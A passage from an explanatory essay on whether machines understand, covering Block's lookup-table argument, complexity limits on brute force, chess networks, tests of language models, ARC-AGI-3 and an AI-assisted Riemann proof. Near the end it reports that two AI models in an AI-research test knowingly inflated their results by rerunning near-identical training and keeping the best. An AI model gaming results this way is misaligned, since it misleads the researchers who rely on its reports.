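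Engineers, however, seldom use extra speed just to finish the same program sooner. With ten times the speed, they can run a program that does ten times as much work in the same time, such as one that checks more chess moves or uses a larger network. This is a different program, so the argument that speed leaves the computation unchanged doesn't apply to it. Extra speed wouldn't be enough to build Ned Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a table, because the table would need unimaginably more storage.

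## Memorised answers, search and the limits of brute force

Block's machine would carry on any conversation by looking up every reply. Nobody could build it, and much of the dispute about it is over whether that matters.

The idea is older than Block. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Six years later, in a passage that Stuart Shieber (2007) quotes in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy wrote that a machine with "a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses" to every possible input would pass, although it wouldn't match our ordinary idea of thinking. They thought a definition of thinking had to cover how a machine arrives at its answers.

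### The intelligence of a toaster

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) works the idea out in detail. The number of conversations that can be typed in an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagines programmers going through them all and keeping those in which one speaker always makes sense. To keep that speaker consistent, they might give the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second line. When the judge answers, the machine picks again from the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. A version that needs less storage keeps a branching tree, with one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point.

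Block's argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.
2. The machine has this capacity, because it holds a sensible reply for every case.
3. But the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". The only intelligence on show is the programmers'.
4. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

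Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, which is closer to grasp than to competence. He supports his verdict on the machine with the story of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and looks like a genius until you find out that he is copying each one's moves against the other, a trick he read about in a comic book. But Block says that a machine with the same contents would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by cosmic accident, even if nothing had been copied, because all it does is a very simple search through a very large memory.

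This claim is narrower than the one Searle drew from the Chinese room, that no program is enough for understanding. Block thinks some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent. He asks only for a certain "richness" of processing, which he admits he can't define. He also doesn't think a mind has to work as ours does. If we made friends with Martians and then discovered that their thinking worked quite differently from ours, he says, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

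The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its inner processes. One apparent flaw is that the machine can't know about anything that happened after its programmers finished. Block answers that ignorance of the news isn't stupidity, and that the machine could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for twenty-five years. It would also respond sensibly if the judge told it the news, because that conversation would be in the store too.

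### How large the table would have to be

Block himself raised the obvious objection that there are too many possible conversations to store. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block supposed, arbitrarily, that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense and that an hour's test uses a hundred sentences. That gives (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>1500</sup>, possible conversations, while the observable universe has about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

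He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. If someone offered a definition of life that covered paper clips, you could reject it without having a better one, and he thinks a definition of intelligence that covers his machine fails in the same way. This argument works against a definition, but it is much weaker against people who treat good conversation as evidence of intelligence, because they only have to worry about machines that could actually exist. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, quoted in McDermott (2013), *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, think Turing was making this more modest kind of claim about the actual world.

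Conversation is hard to analyse, so the computer scientist Hector Levesque moved the problem to arithmetic. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), he imagines a person who can't add, sitting in a room with a book. People pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to pass back the total of each list.

Book A gives the total for every possible list. Each list has twenty numbers, and each number can take ten billion values, so the book needs (10<sup>10</sup>)<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>200</sup>, entries. Even if the universe had 10<sup>100</sup> atoms, Levesque's generous estimate, each atom would have to hold 10<sup>100</sup> entries. Storing only some of the totals doesn't help, because a book with 10<sup>20</sup> entries, about the most he thought anyone could build, would have a one in 10<sup>180</sup> chance of containing a random list.

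Book B is a pamphlet containing a table of the 100 sums of two single digits and instructions for using it. The reader starts with the right-hand column, adds its digits one by one to a running total, writes down the last digit of the total, and carries the rest to the next column. In Levesque's version, adding one digit takes three look-ups, so adding twenty ten-digit numbers takes 600. He says someone who memorises Book B has learned to add.

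Both books contain a table, so a table can't be what separates them. Levesque also considers a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, which takes 10<sup>20</sup> entries. A person who uses it repeatedly to total a list of twenty numbers is adding in base ten billion, and Levesque counts that as adding. But if the task were only ever to add two such numbers, a person who had memorised every entry still wouldn't know how to add, because a single look-up doesn't show what to do with a longer number. This person has the answers but no method for getting more, like the child who knows seven eights but can't find seven thirteens.

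Levesque concludes that if no possible book can fake addition, none can fake Chinese, and that a man who memorised Searle's rule book would therefore know Chinese. His argument does rule out a book that merely lists replies, but Searle never said his book was a list, and it could be a compact program like Book B. Levesque also concedes that someone who has memorised Book B may never have heard of numbers and may not realise he is adding, which is very close to the position of Searle's man in the room.

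### How long a memoriser could last

Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, asked how long a memorising machine could keep up a conversation. He used the interactive proof, a technique from computer science in which a checker asks someone random questions until luck can no longer plausibly explain the right answers. If 75 of 100 darts thrown at random at a partly red board land on red, probably more than half the board is red. Similarly, a system that could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations would have less than one chance in 500 of handling 75 out of 100 chosen at random. With 1,000 conversations, the chance of such a fluke falls to about one in 10<sup>27</sup>. So a memoriser that keeps passing must have stored replies for a large share of all possible conversations, including ones nobody tried.

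English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of conversations the machine has to cover. Shieber estimates that the universe can store fewer than 10<sup>200</sup> bits, even if the smallest volume that physics recognises could hold one bit. Since 10<sup>200</sup> is about 2<sup>670</sup>, the machine can only cover conversations of up to about 670 characters, which is about 140 words or less than a minute of speech. Even if the estimate were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the limit would be about 800 words, or under five minutes.

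Most replies in a store the size of the universe would also take billions of years to arrive. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) accounted for the time light needs to reach the stored reply and return. This cut the longest conversation the store could cover from about 37 seconds to 27, and to 18 with a stricter bound on storage from research on quantum gravity. A store that extends a mile in every direction and packs a trillion bits into each cubic centimetre could cover less than six seconds.

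Block suggested that matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, so his tapes could fit inside a human head. Shieber replied that the bound from quantum gravity holds however finely matter divides. His argument removes one alternative explanation for passing Turing's test, that the machine memorised the conversation. He grants that Block's machine is logically possible, and he doesn't claim to have shown that whatever passes the test is intelligent.

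A program could fall somewhere between a complete table and a mind. Block mentions a hybrid that combines a modest store of conversations with some tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, thinks Block badly underestimates the problem. He calculates that there are more than 10<sup>367</sup> possible messages of up to 500 characters made mostly of common words. Over fifty exchanges, the tree would have more than 10<sup>17,000</sup> branches. Storing the judge's name would let a single branch serve for both "Pradeep" and "Michio", but tricks like this barely reduce such a number. To shrink the tree enough, programmers would have to work out how grammar, knowledge and changes of topic fit together, which McDermott says is simply AI research.

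McDermott also disputes Block's claim that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster. Suppose a program modelled Aunt Bertha's mind and could talk as she does. Compilers, which translate programs into a form that machines can run, sometimes "unroll" a loop to save time, for example by replacing "do A three times" with "do A, do A, do A". A conversation of limited length has a finite number of turns, so a compiler could unroll the entire program step by step into a giant list of instructions of the form "if the judge types this, print that", which is Block's machine. Since no step changes what the program would say, McDermott asks at which step the intelligence disappears.

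A chain of small steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because small changes can add up to a large one, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. McDermott's own rules also raise a difficulty. He excludes any table that a team of actors has compiled by imagining what Aunt Bertha would say, because the judge would in effect be talking to the actors after a delay. But the compiler of a table he allows would seem to have to work out what the model of Aunt Bertha would say in every possible conversation. A follower of Block could answer that any thinking took place while the table was being compiled, and that the table is a recording of it. McDermott's argument does show that we can't tell whether something is a mere recording without knowing where it came from.

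### Why the cost of computing matters

Daniel Dennett heard an early version of Block's paper in 1978 and proposed a repair to its definition of intelligence. He added the requirement that the capacity to reply sensibly come from some method that avoids exponential growth, in which each additional step multiplies the resources needed. Block answered that Dennett had conceded Block's main point by setting a condition on what goes on inside the machine. Block was right, but the condition is still a good one.

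Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. In his 2011 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a program could in principle pass a conversation test of fixed length by looking up its replies in a giant table. The open question is whether a program could pass using time and memory that grow moderately with the length of the conversation, say with its square or cube.

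Aaronson applied the same thinking to knowledge. When he wrote, the largest known prime number was 2<sup>43,112,609</sup> − 1. The phrase "the next prime after that one" also describes exactly one number, and a short program would eventually print it, but nobody would claim to know which number it is. He suggested that knowing a number requires a method that provably produces its digits in a reasonable time.

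He also considered the claim that, under a suitable labelling, the molecules in a waterfall could count as playing chess. Any labelling that turned the splashes into good moves would have to compute those moves itself, so the waterfall would contribute nothing.

A program with limited memory that answers an enormous range of questions must compress the answers by using regularities among them, as Book B does. David Dowe and Alan Hájek, whose proposal McDermott describes, would require a program to pass the conversation test and also to be small enough that it must have compressed information about the world. Some accounts of understanding in the first section also measure it by how compact a model is.

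Learning theory explains why compact rules carry over to new cases. A rule that is wrong in at least 1 percent of cases has at most a 0.99<sup>m</sup> chance of fitting m randomly chosen examples. About 2<sup>1000</sup> rules can be written in 1,000 bits, and with 71,000 examples the chance that any rule that inaccurate fits them all is less than one in a million. So a rule of that length that fits all the examples is almost certainly right at least 99 percent of the time on further cases of the same kind. A table has no such guarantee, because checking some entries gives no information about the rest. The guarantee for rules doesn't extend to cases of a different kind, which are usually the ones that distinguish understanding from mere competence.

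None of this shows whether a system understands in Searle's sense, because a rule for handling symbols, however short, doesn't specify what they mean. Compression is evidence of grasp and a reason to believe that a system didn't memorise its answers, but someone could accept every calculation here and still doubt that a program's words are about anything.

### What faster hardware buys

Search takes little storage, because a program can generate each possibility, check it and throw it away, but it can take a long time. If a problem has n yes-or-no choices, there are 2<sup>n</sup> combinations to check, and each extra choice doubles the work. A thousand is about 2<sup>10</sup>, so a machine that runs a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time.

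The table gives the largest n that a machine could finish in a day, for three methods whose work grows at different rates.

| Steps a second | Method needing 2<sup>n</sup> steps | Method needing 2<sup>√n</sup> steps | Method needing n<sup>2</sup> steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One billion | 46 | 2,100 | 9.3 million |
| One trillion | 56 | 3,200 | 290 million |
| One quadrillion | 66 | 4,400 | 9.3 billion |

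Changing the method does far more than changing the hardware. A billion-step machine with the middle method gets much further than a quadrillion-step machine with the first. So people who say that brute force can't reach some ability are usually assuming that no better method exists, which is very hard to prove.

The standard example is 3-SAT. Each condition in the problem lists three statements, at least one of which must hold, and each statement makes some variable true or false. The task is to find out whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every condition. Before 2026, the best methods with a proven running time took about 1.31<sup>n</sup> steps for n variables. That beats trying all 2<sup>n</sup> assignments, but a computer a thousand times faster could still handle only about 26 more variables in the same time. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the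 Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every method needs at least 2<sup>δn</sup> steps in the worst case for some fixed δ above zero, so the number of steps must grow exponentially. Researchers then used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard.

Nobody had proved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because a proof would have to cover every possible method, including ones no one has thought of. *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (Allender and Williams, 2025) rejected a published proof of a similar claim because the proof made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an AI system, and Anthropic published a refutation of its own. The blog *Computational Complexity* covered the news in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (2026).

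3-SAT therefore has a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. The middle column of the table illustrates such growth but does not show the running time of the new algorithms. It is still unknown whether P equals NP, that is, whether a computer can solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Polynomial time means a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of n. A method that took 2<sup>√n</sup> steps would refute the hypothesis without settling whether P equals NP, because 2<sup>√n</sup> eventually exceeds every fixed power of n.

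Most of Aaronson's points still hold because they never depended on the hypothesis. The size of Block's table comes from counting conversations, and no algorithm changes the count. His points about primes and the waterfall concern what a method must do to deserve credit for an answer. The learning-theory result is a theorem. Arguments that rely on P and NP being different, such as the argument that finding a proof is in general much harder than checking one, still rest on a conjecture. Arguments of the form "this problem is as hard as 3-SAT, so it takes exponential time" no longer hold, and we can be somewhat less confident that a task which now looks like blind search will always need it.

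### Chess with less and less search

Chess has about 10<sup>44</sup> legal positions. At 200 million positions a second, visiting each once would take more than 10<sup>28</sup> years, so no person or program plays by searching every position.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second. It followed possible lines of play and scored the positions at the end of each with a formula that weighed thousands of features, which its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. It also stored openings and endgames. A typical position offers about 35 moves, so searching one move deeper, counting each player's turn as a move, multiplies the work by about 35, or by about six if the program skips every line it can prove irrelevant. Even in that ideal case, a machine a thousand times faster would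 search only about four moves deeper. Better scoring of positions could therefore make up for a large difference in speed.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned that judgment for itself. It began with only the rules, played millions of games against itself, and trained a neural network to estimate which moves deserved attention and who was likely to win. In results David Silver and colleagues published in 2018, it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional engines, winning 155 and losing 6. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, but AlphaZero did much more arithmetic on each position. Much of its computation also took place before the match, when thousands of specialised chips produced its training games.

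In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further and removed the look-ahead. They trained a network of 270 million adjustable numbers on about 15 billion examples, made by having Stockfish score positions from ten million games. In play, the network scored each legal move and chose the one with the highest score, without considering any reply. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster strength, although ratings there tend to be higher than official ones.

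The network can't be a lookup table in Block's sense, because 15 billion examples are a tiny fraction of the 10<sup>44</sup> possible positions, and most games soon reach a position that nobody has played before. Its judgment does come from Stockfish's searches, and in that respect it resembles Jones, who borrowed his moves from grandmasters. But Jones needed a grandmaster at the other board for every move, while the network plays well in positions that Stockfish never scored for it.

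De Regt and Dieks called a theory intelligible to scientists if they can see its consequences without doing the exact calculation. The network does something similar with a chess position, but it can't explain why a move is good. It also takes only the current board as input, so it couldn't detect when a third repetition of a position would let its opponent claim a draw, and the researchers had to add a separate check. If someone changed how the bishop moves, the network would go on evaluating positions by the old rule until it was retrained.

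## What tests of large language models show about understanding

In most experiments on understanding in language models, researchers take a task the model does well, change it, and see whether the skill survives. A similar change in chess, such as a new rule for how the bishop moves, would trip up DeepMind's chess network. In this section, "understanding" means a grasp that carries over to new cases, which is what these experiments test. They have little bearing on whether a model's words have meaning, and none on whether it feels anything.

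### Two camps, and a test that gave away its answers

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) described a field split into two camps. Optimists held that large networks truly understand language and can reason generally, though not yet as well as people, and many expected bigger networks and more text to close the gap. Sceptics held that predicting words teaches a system the form of language but not its meaning. One sceptical essay claimed that a system trained on text alone would never come close to human intelligence, even if it were trained "until the heat death of the universe".

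Optimists expect models to make fewer strange mistakes as they grow, and to apply their skills to tasks they weren't trained on. Sceptics expect models to do well on questions that resemble their training text, and badly when the questions lack the patterns they relied on.

In one test, BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, read short arguments and chose which of two statements fitted each one. One argument held that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The choice was between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT scored almost as well as people. As sceptics would predict, though, it was following a cue that the testers hadn't noticed, just as Clever Hans had. Certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When researchers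 altered the questions so that those words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to roughly what guessing would produce.

Mitchell and Krakauer suspected that much larger models would pick up cues too subtle for anyone to find. This is reasonable but hard to refute, because a sceptic can always attribute a success to a cue nobody has found yet. They also asked whether it would still make sense to call such cues "spurious" if they one day gave machines abilities equal to human understanding.

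### Correct definitions and wrong examples

A person who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, reports a test of whether the same is true of language models. The study covered seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined, by judging whether an example fitted, writing an example, or editing one so that it did or didn't fit.

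The models failed 40 percent of the writing tasks and 40 percent of the editing tasks. When judging examples, they got a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no questions wrong, compared with half if they had guessed. The paper reports this as a failure rate of 0.55 because it doubles the figure so that 1 means guessing. In one case GPT-4o accurately explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that they didn't.

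The researchers also asked models to write an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through a problem at length before answering, did so less than 2 percent of the time. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on a test in which models wrote follow-ups to exam questions they had answered correctly, then answered the follow-ups and graded their own answers.

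Many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but fail to find one, so a correct definition may be a weak sign of understanding in people too. The researchers anticipated this and looked at cases where a model had also classified several examples correctly, but its performance on further examples improved only modestly. They didn't give people the same tasks, and relied instead on examples of mistakes that they thought nobody who understood the concept would make. Some of the tasks are also poorly suited to language models, which process text as tokens and can't hear whether two words rhyme. Others depend on judgments that experts can dispute, such as whether a Reddit post shows a psychological bias. Neither problem affects the game theory questions, many of which have answers that a program can check.

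The models were Llama 3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. The self-grading tests also included o1-mini and o3-mini. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures don't cover models released in 2026.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Mitchell and Krakauer use the history of planetary motion to illustrate how understanding grows when people replace a description that fits the facts with a shorter one that gives their cause. Early in the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which lets astronomers predict where Mars will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies that grows with their masses and shrinks with the square of the distance between them. His law also covers moons, tides and falling apples.

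In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the paths of planets. It became very accurate, but Kepler's ellipses also give accurate predictions, so accuracy alone couldn't show whether the network had found Newton's law. The researchers then gave it a small amount of information about forces, which should have been enough for a network that had learned Newton's law to predict the remaining forces correctly. Its force predictions showed no tendency towards Newtonian mechanics, and when the researchers searched for a formula that matched them, they got a nonsensical law.

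The network was competent at its task without understanding it, although this evidence concerns only one kind of small network. It was about the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and was trained only on orbits, using up to 20 billion tokens. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) returned to the problem because nobody knew why the network had failed. It examines the role of inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to favour some rules over others when several fit the data.

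In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. It learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers could read the state of the board from the numbers inside the network. When they changed the numbers that stood for certain squares, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. So the network was using an internal model of the board, and not only reproducing common sequences of moves.

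One explanation for the difference is that each network learned what its task required. It is hard to tell which Othello moves are legal without knowing which discs are where, but a network can predict a planet's next position from its path so far without working out a force. If so, a system that predicts something well has not necessarily found its cause.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz sort findings like these into three grades of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when one internal feature represents the same thing across its different forms. For example, Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. A model that also tracks facts as they change, as the Othello network does, has what they call state-of-the-world understanding.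 The highest grade requires the model to rely on a compact mechanism instead of memorised facts.

Beckmann and Queloz don't think models understand as people do, because a model often runs several mechanisms side by side. For example, research on addition has found that some language models estimate the rough size of a total, separately work out remainders, such as whether it is odd or even, and combine the two into an answer. Both mechanisms use real regularities of arithmetic, and the rough estimate resembles the one a person would make to catch a wrong answer on a calculator. But a system like this can use a sound mechanism for one question and a shallow shortcut for the next, and its answers may not reveal which it used. The experiments Beckmann and Queloz draw on cover models up to early 2025, some of them tiny networks that researchers built for the purpose.

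### A puzzle with a thousand moves

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To move ten discs, you move the top nine to the spare peg, move the largest, and move the nine back on top of it. You move the nine in the same way. Anyone who sees this can solve the puzzle for any number of discs, but each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. Seven discs take 127 moves and ten take 1,023.

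In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple researchers used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to test models trained to reason step by step (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini). The models solved small stacks, but their accuracy collapsed at seven or eight discs. Critics objected that the full list of moves was too long for the models to write out. The researchers answered that the errors came far too early for length to be the cause, at around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight discs and within about the first 100 moves for ten. They concluded that the models had a problem with reasoning.

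Early errors don't settle whether a model understands the method either. Suppose a model knows the method but gets each move wrong 1 percent of the time. Its first mistake will come after about 100 moves on average, however long the solution is. Its chance of completing the 1,023 moves for ten discs without an error is about 1 in 30,000, and only 36 percent even if it gets just one move in a thousand wrong. A person writing out that many moves by hand would probably slip too, although they might notice and go back. It's hard to tell from the test whether a model doesn't see the pattern or sees it and executes it carelessly.

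*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that models did well on the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs when they could write a short program to print the solution, which takes 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded. The comment calls these tests preliminary. They are also weak evidence of understanding, because the Hanoi program is a standard exercise in programming courses and must have appeared many times in the models' training data.

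*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that some starting positions in River Crossing, another of Apple's puzzles, had no solution, so a model's failure on them shows nothing about how it reasons.

### Games without instructions

By 2026 the best evidence for the optimists came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that people and machines play without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, follows François Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills. Players have to work out the controls and the aim, then plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions they need, so pressing buttons until something works earns very little.

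OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 percent or 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. The harness matters because a language model retains nothing from one request to the next unless the software supplies it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

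| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A model playing under the Standard harness is like a person who loses their memory after every move and has only a notebook to go by. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar handicap. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent once the software kept its private reasoning between actions and condensed old material instead of deleting it. People remember their own moves, so the Provider Adapter result is the fairer comparison with people. The Standard result is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games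 under those conditions too.

To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it didn't select for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Leaving out people who didn't finish makes the baseline harder to beat, though the people who did were still ordinary players playing the games for the first time.

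Before launch, ARC Prize expected that machines might solve the games but would need far more exploration than people. Astra did not need far more, and its notes suggest why. It recorded the rules and positions in a shorthand of its own, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and listed its planned moves in order. In a separate trial, it could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it built a solver for the maze, then added the rules of combat and the patrols' movements, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

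This is much closer to grasp than anything in the tests of 2025. Astra might still be searching through possible moves before it acts, but that search needs a model of how the game works, which Astra had to build from a few observations. The result is also slightly relevant to meaning, because the coordinates in Astra's notes stood for a position that changed when Astra moved. Defenders of the robot reply asked for this sort of connection with the world. Searle would answer that the game only gives the model more symbols.

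It is less clear how far this ability extends. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real situations lack. Developers can also prepare their models using the published games and imitations of them, so some of Astra's success may come from familiarity with this type of puzzle, although the 62.7 and 99.9 percent scores come from a set of games that isn't public.

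### A proof that nobody had read

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, predicts that the prime numbers are spaced as evenly as they could be. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, without a written argument. The next day the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct.

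Lean can confirm that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement is the famous problem. People had to check that. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* says the two communities verified it, along with the validity of the logic, which they tested with several independent programs. The central part of Lean accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Applying those rules doesn't require knowing what a prime number is, so Searle's man could do it with a rule book and enough time. The check therefore established that the theorem is true, but not that Claude, Alpöge or anyone else understood why.

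Evidence about Claude's understanding has to come from how it found the proof. It couldn't have memorised one, because none existed. Blind search couldn't have worked either. Lean rejects invalid steps, but endless valid steps lead nowhere, so something had to pick out the useful ones.

Alpöge made some of the choices himself. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger Zvi quotes the letter in which Alpöge says he combined two quite different ideas in a simplified problem and then guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real one. They modeled their argument on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude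 proposed a length of √X, which Alpöge expected to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

If the account is right, Claude applied a principle from a familiar case to one where the usual method fails, which is almost the definition of understanding. But Alpöge isn't yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he warned his description of them relied on a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". The account of how Claude found the proof depends on that description, though the proof itself does not.

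On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines, not counting comments and blank lines. Techno-Science's *Hypothèse de Riemann : une blague ?* (2026) also describes a version of about 300,000 lines that the team wrote to be easier to read. Some accounts measure understanding by compression, and by that measure a proof 230 times shorter looks like a large gain. Some of the cut was tidying. Alpöge had admitted that the original was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and deleting unused code takes little insight. However, HeadTopics' *Riemann hypothesis* reports that the revision went beyond cleaning up, and that Claude wrote both the new code and its explanations.

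The proof's 76,000 lines of code don't show a mathematician why the theorem holds. After the proof passed its checks, the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, said that no human understood it yet. Krenn and his co-authors imagined scientists with an all-knowing oracle. Mathematicians were in much the same position, though they could at least examine the proof piece by piece.

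Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo soon wrote an outline of the proof with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The outline, described in Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, explains the basic argument in 15 steps. One of the main ideas is to build mathematical objects that are divisible so many times over that this conflicts with a limit on their size. Being able to state that idea is closer to what most people mean by understanding a proof than having any version of the code. The AI systems helped to explain the proof, and explaining is one of the abilities that count as understanding, but an early version of Rubinstein's full exposition ran to 265 pages and still had gaps.

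The method may also work for new cases. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension to a wider family of functions, again in Lean. The extension assumes three outside results, and someone still has to check that they match the published theorems.

### Inventing a training method

The ability that produced the Riemann proof might not extend far beyond mathematics and code. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that future models could solve the toughest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. A test of research in machine learning found limits in a field much closer to mathematics and code.

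*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that the research group Epoch AI published in October. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on an AI chip and asked for a new way to improve a trained model. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO.

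On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement. The method also slowed training, and after Epoch accounted for that, the figure was 15 percent. Much of the improvement seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Failing to invent SDPO is weak evidence that a model doesn't understand machine learning. Most researchers who understand the subject didn't invent SDPO either, and Epoch chose a method that was already known to work. Later models provide better evidence because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra built its method from a partial reconstruction of SDPO, and Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several bad results. Neither matched the original, although a researcher who understood the paper should be able to reproduce the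 method with enough time.

Sol and Fable 5 also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best, so that random variation made a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the trained model). Both models' working notes show that they recognised the scores would be misleading. They understood the statistics well enough to misuse them, and a reader of their write-ups would have credited them with a discovery they hadn't made.

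AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar experiment with less definite goals. Researchers gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars to spend on computing. The people who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts, though they may have been biased, since they knew that an AI had written the attempts and may have preferred their own approach. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but abandoned them after trying them on poor or artificial data. When the agents reviewed their own drafts, they found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but they added caveats to their findings instead of trying another approach.

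## Narrow AI and general intelligence

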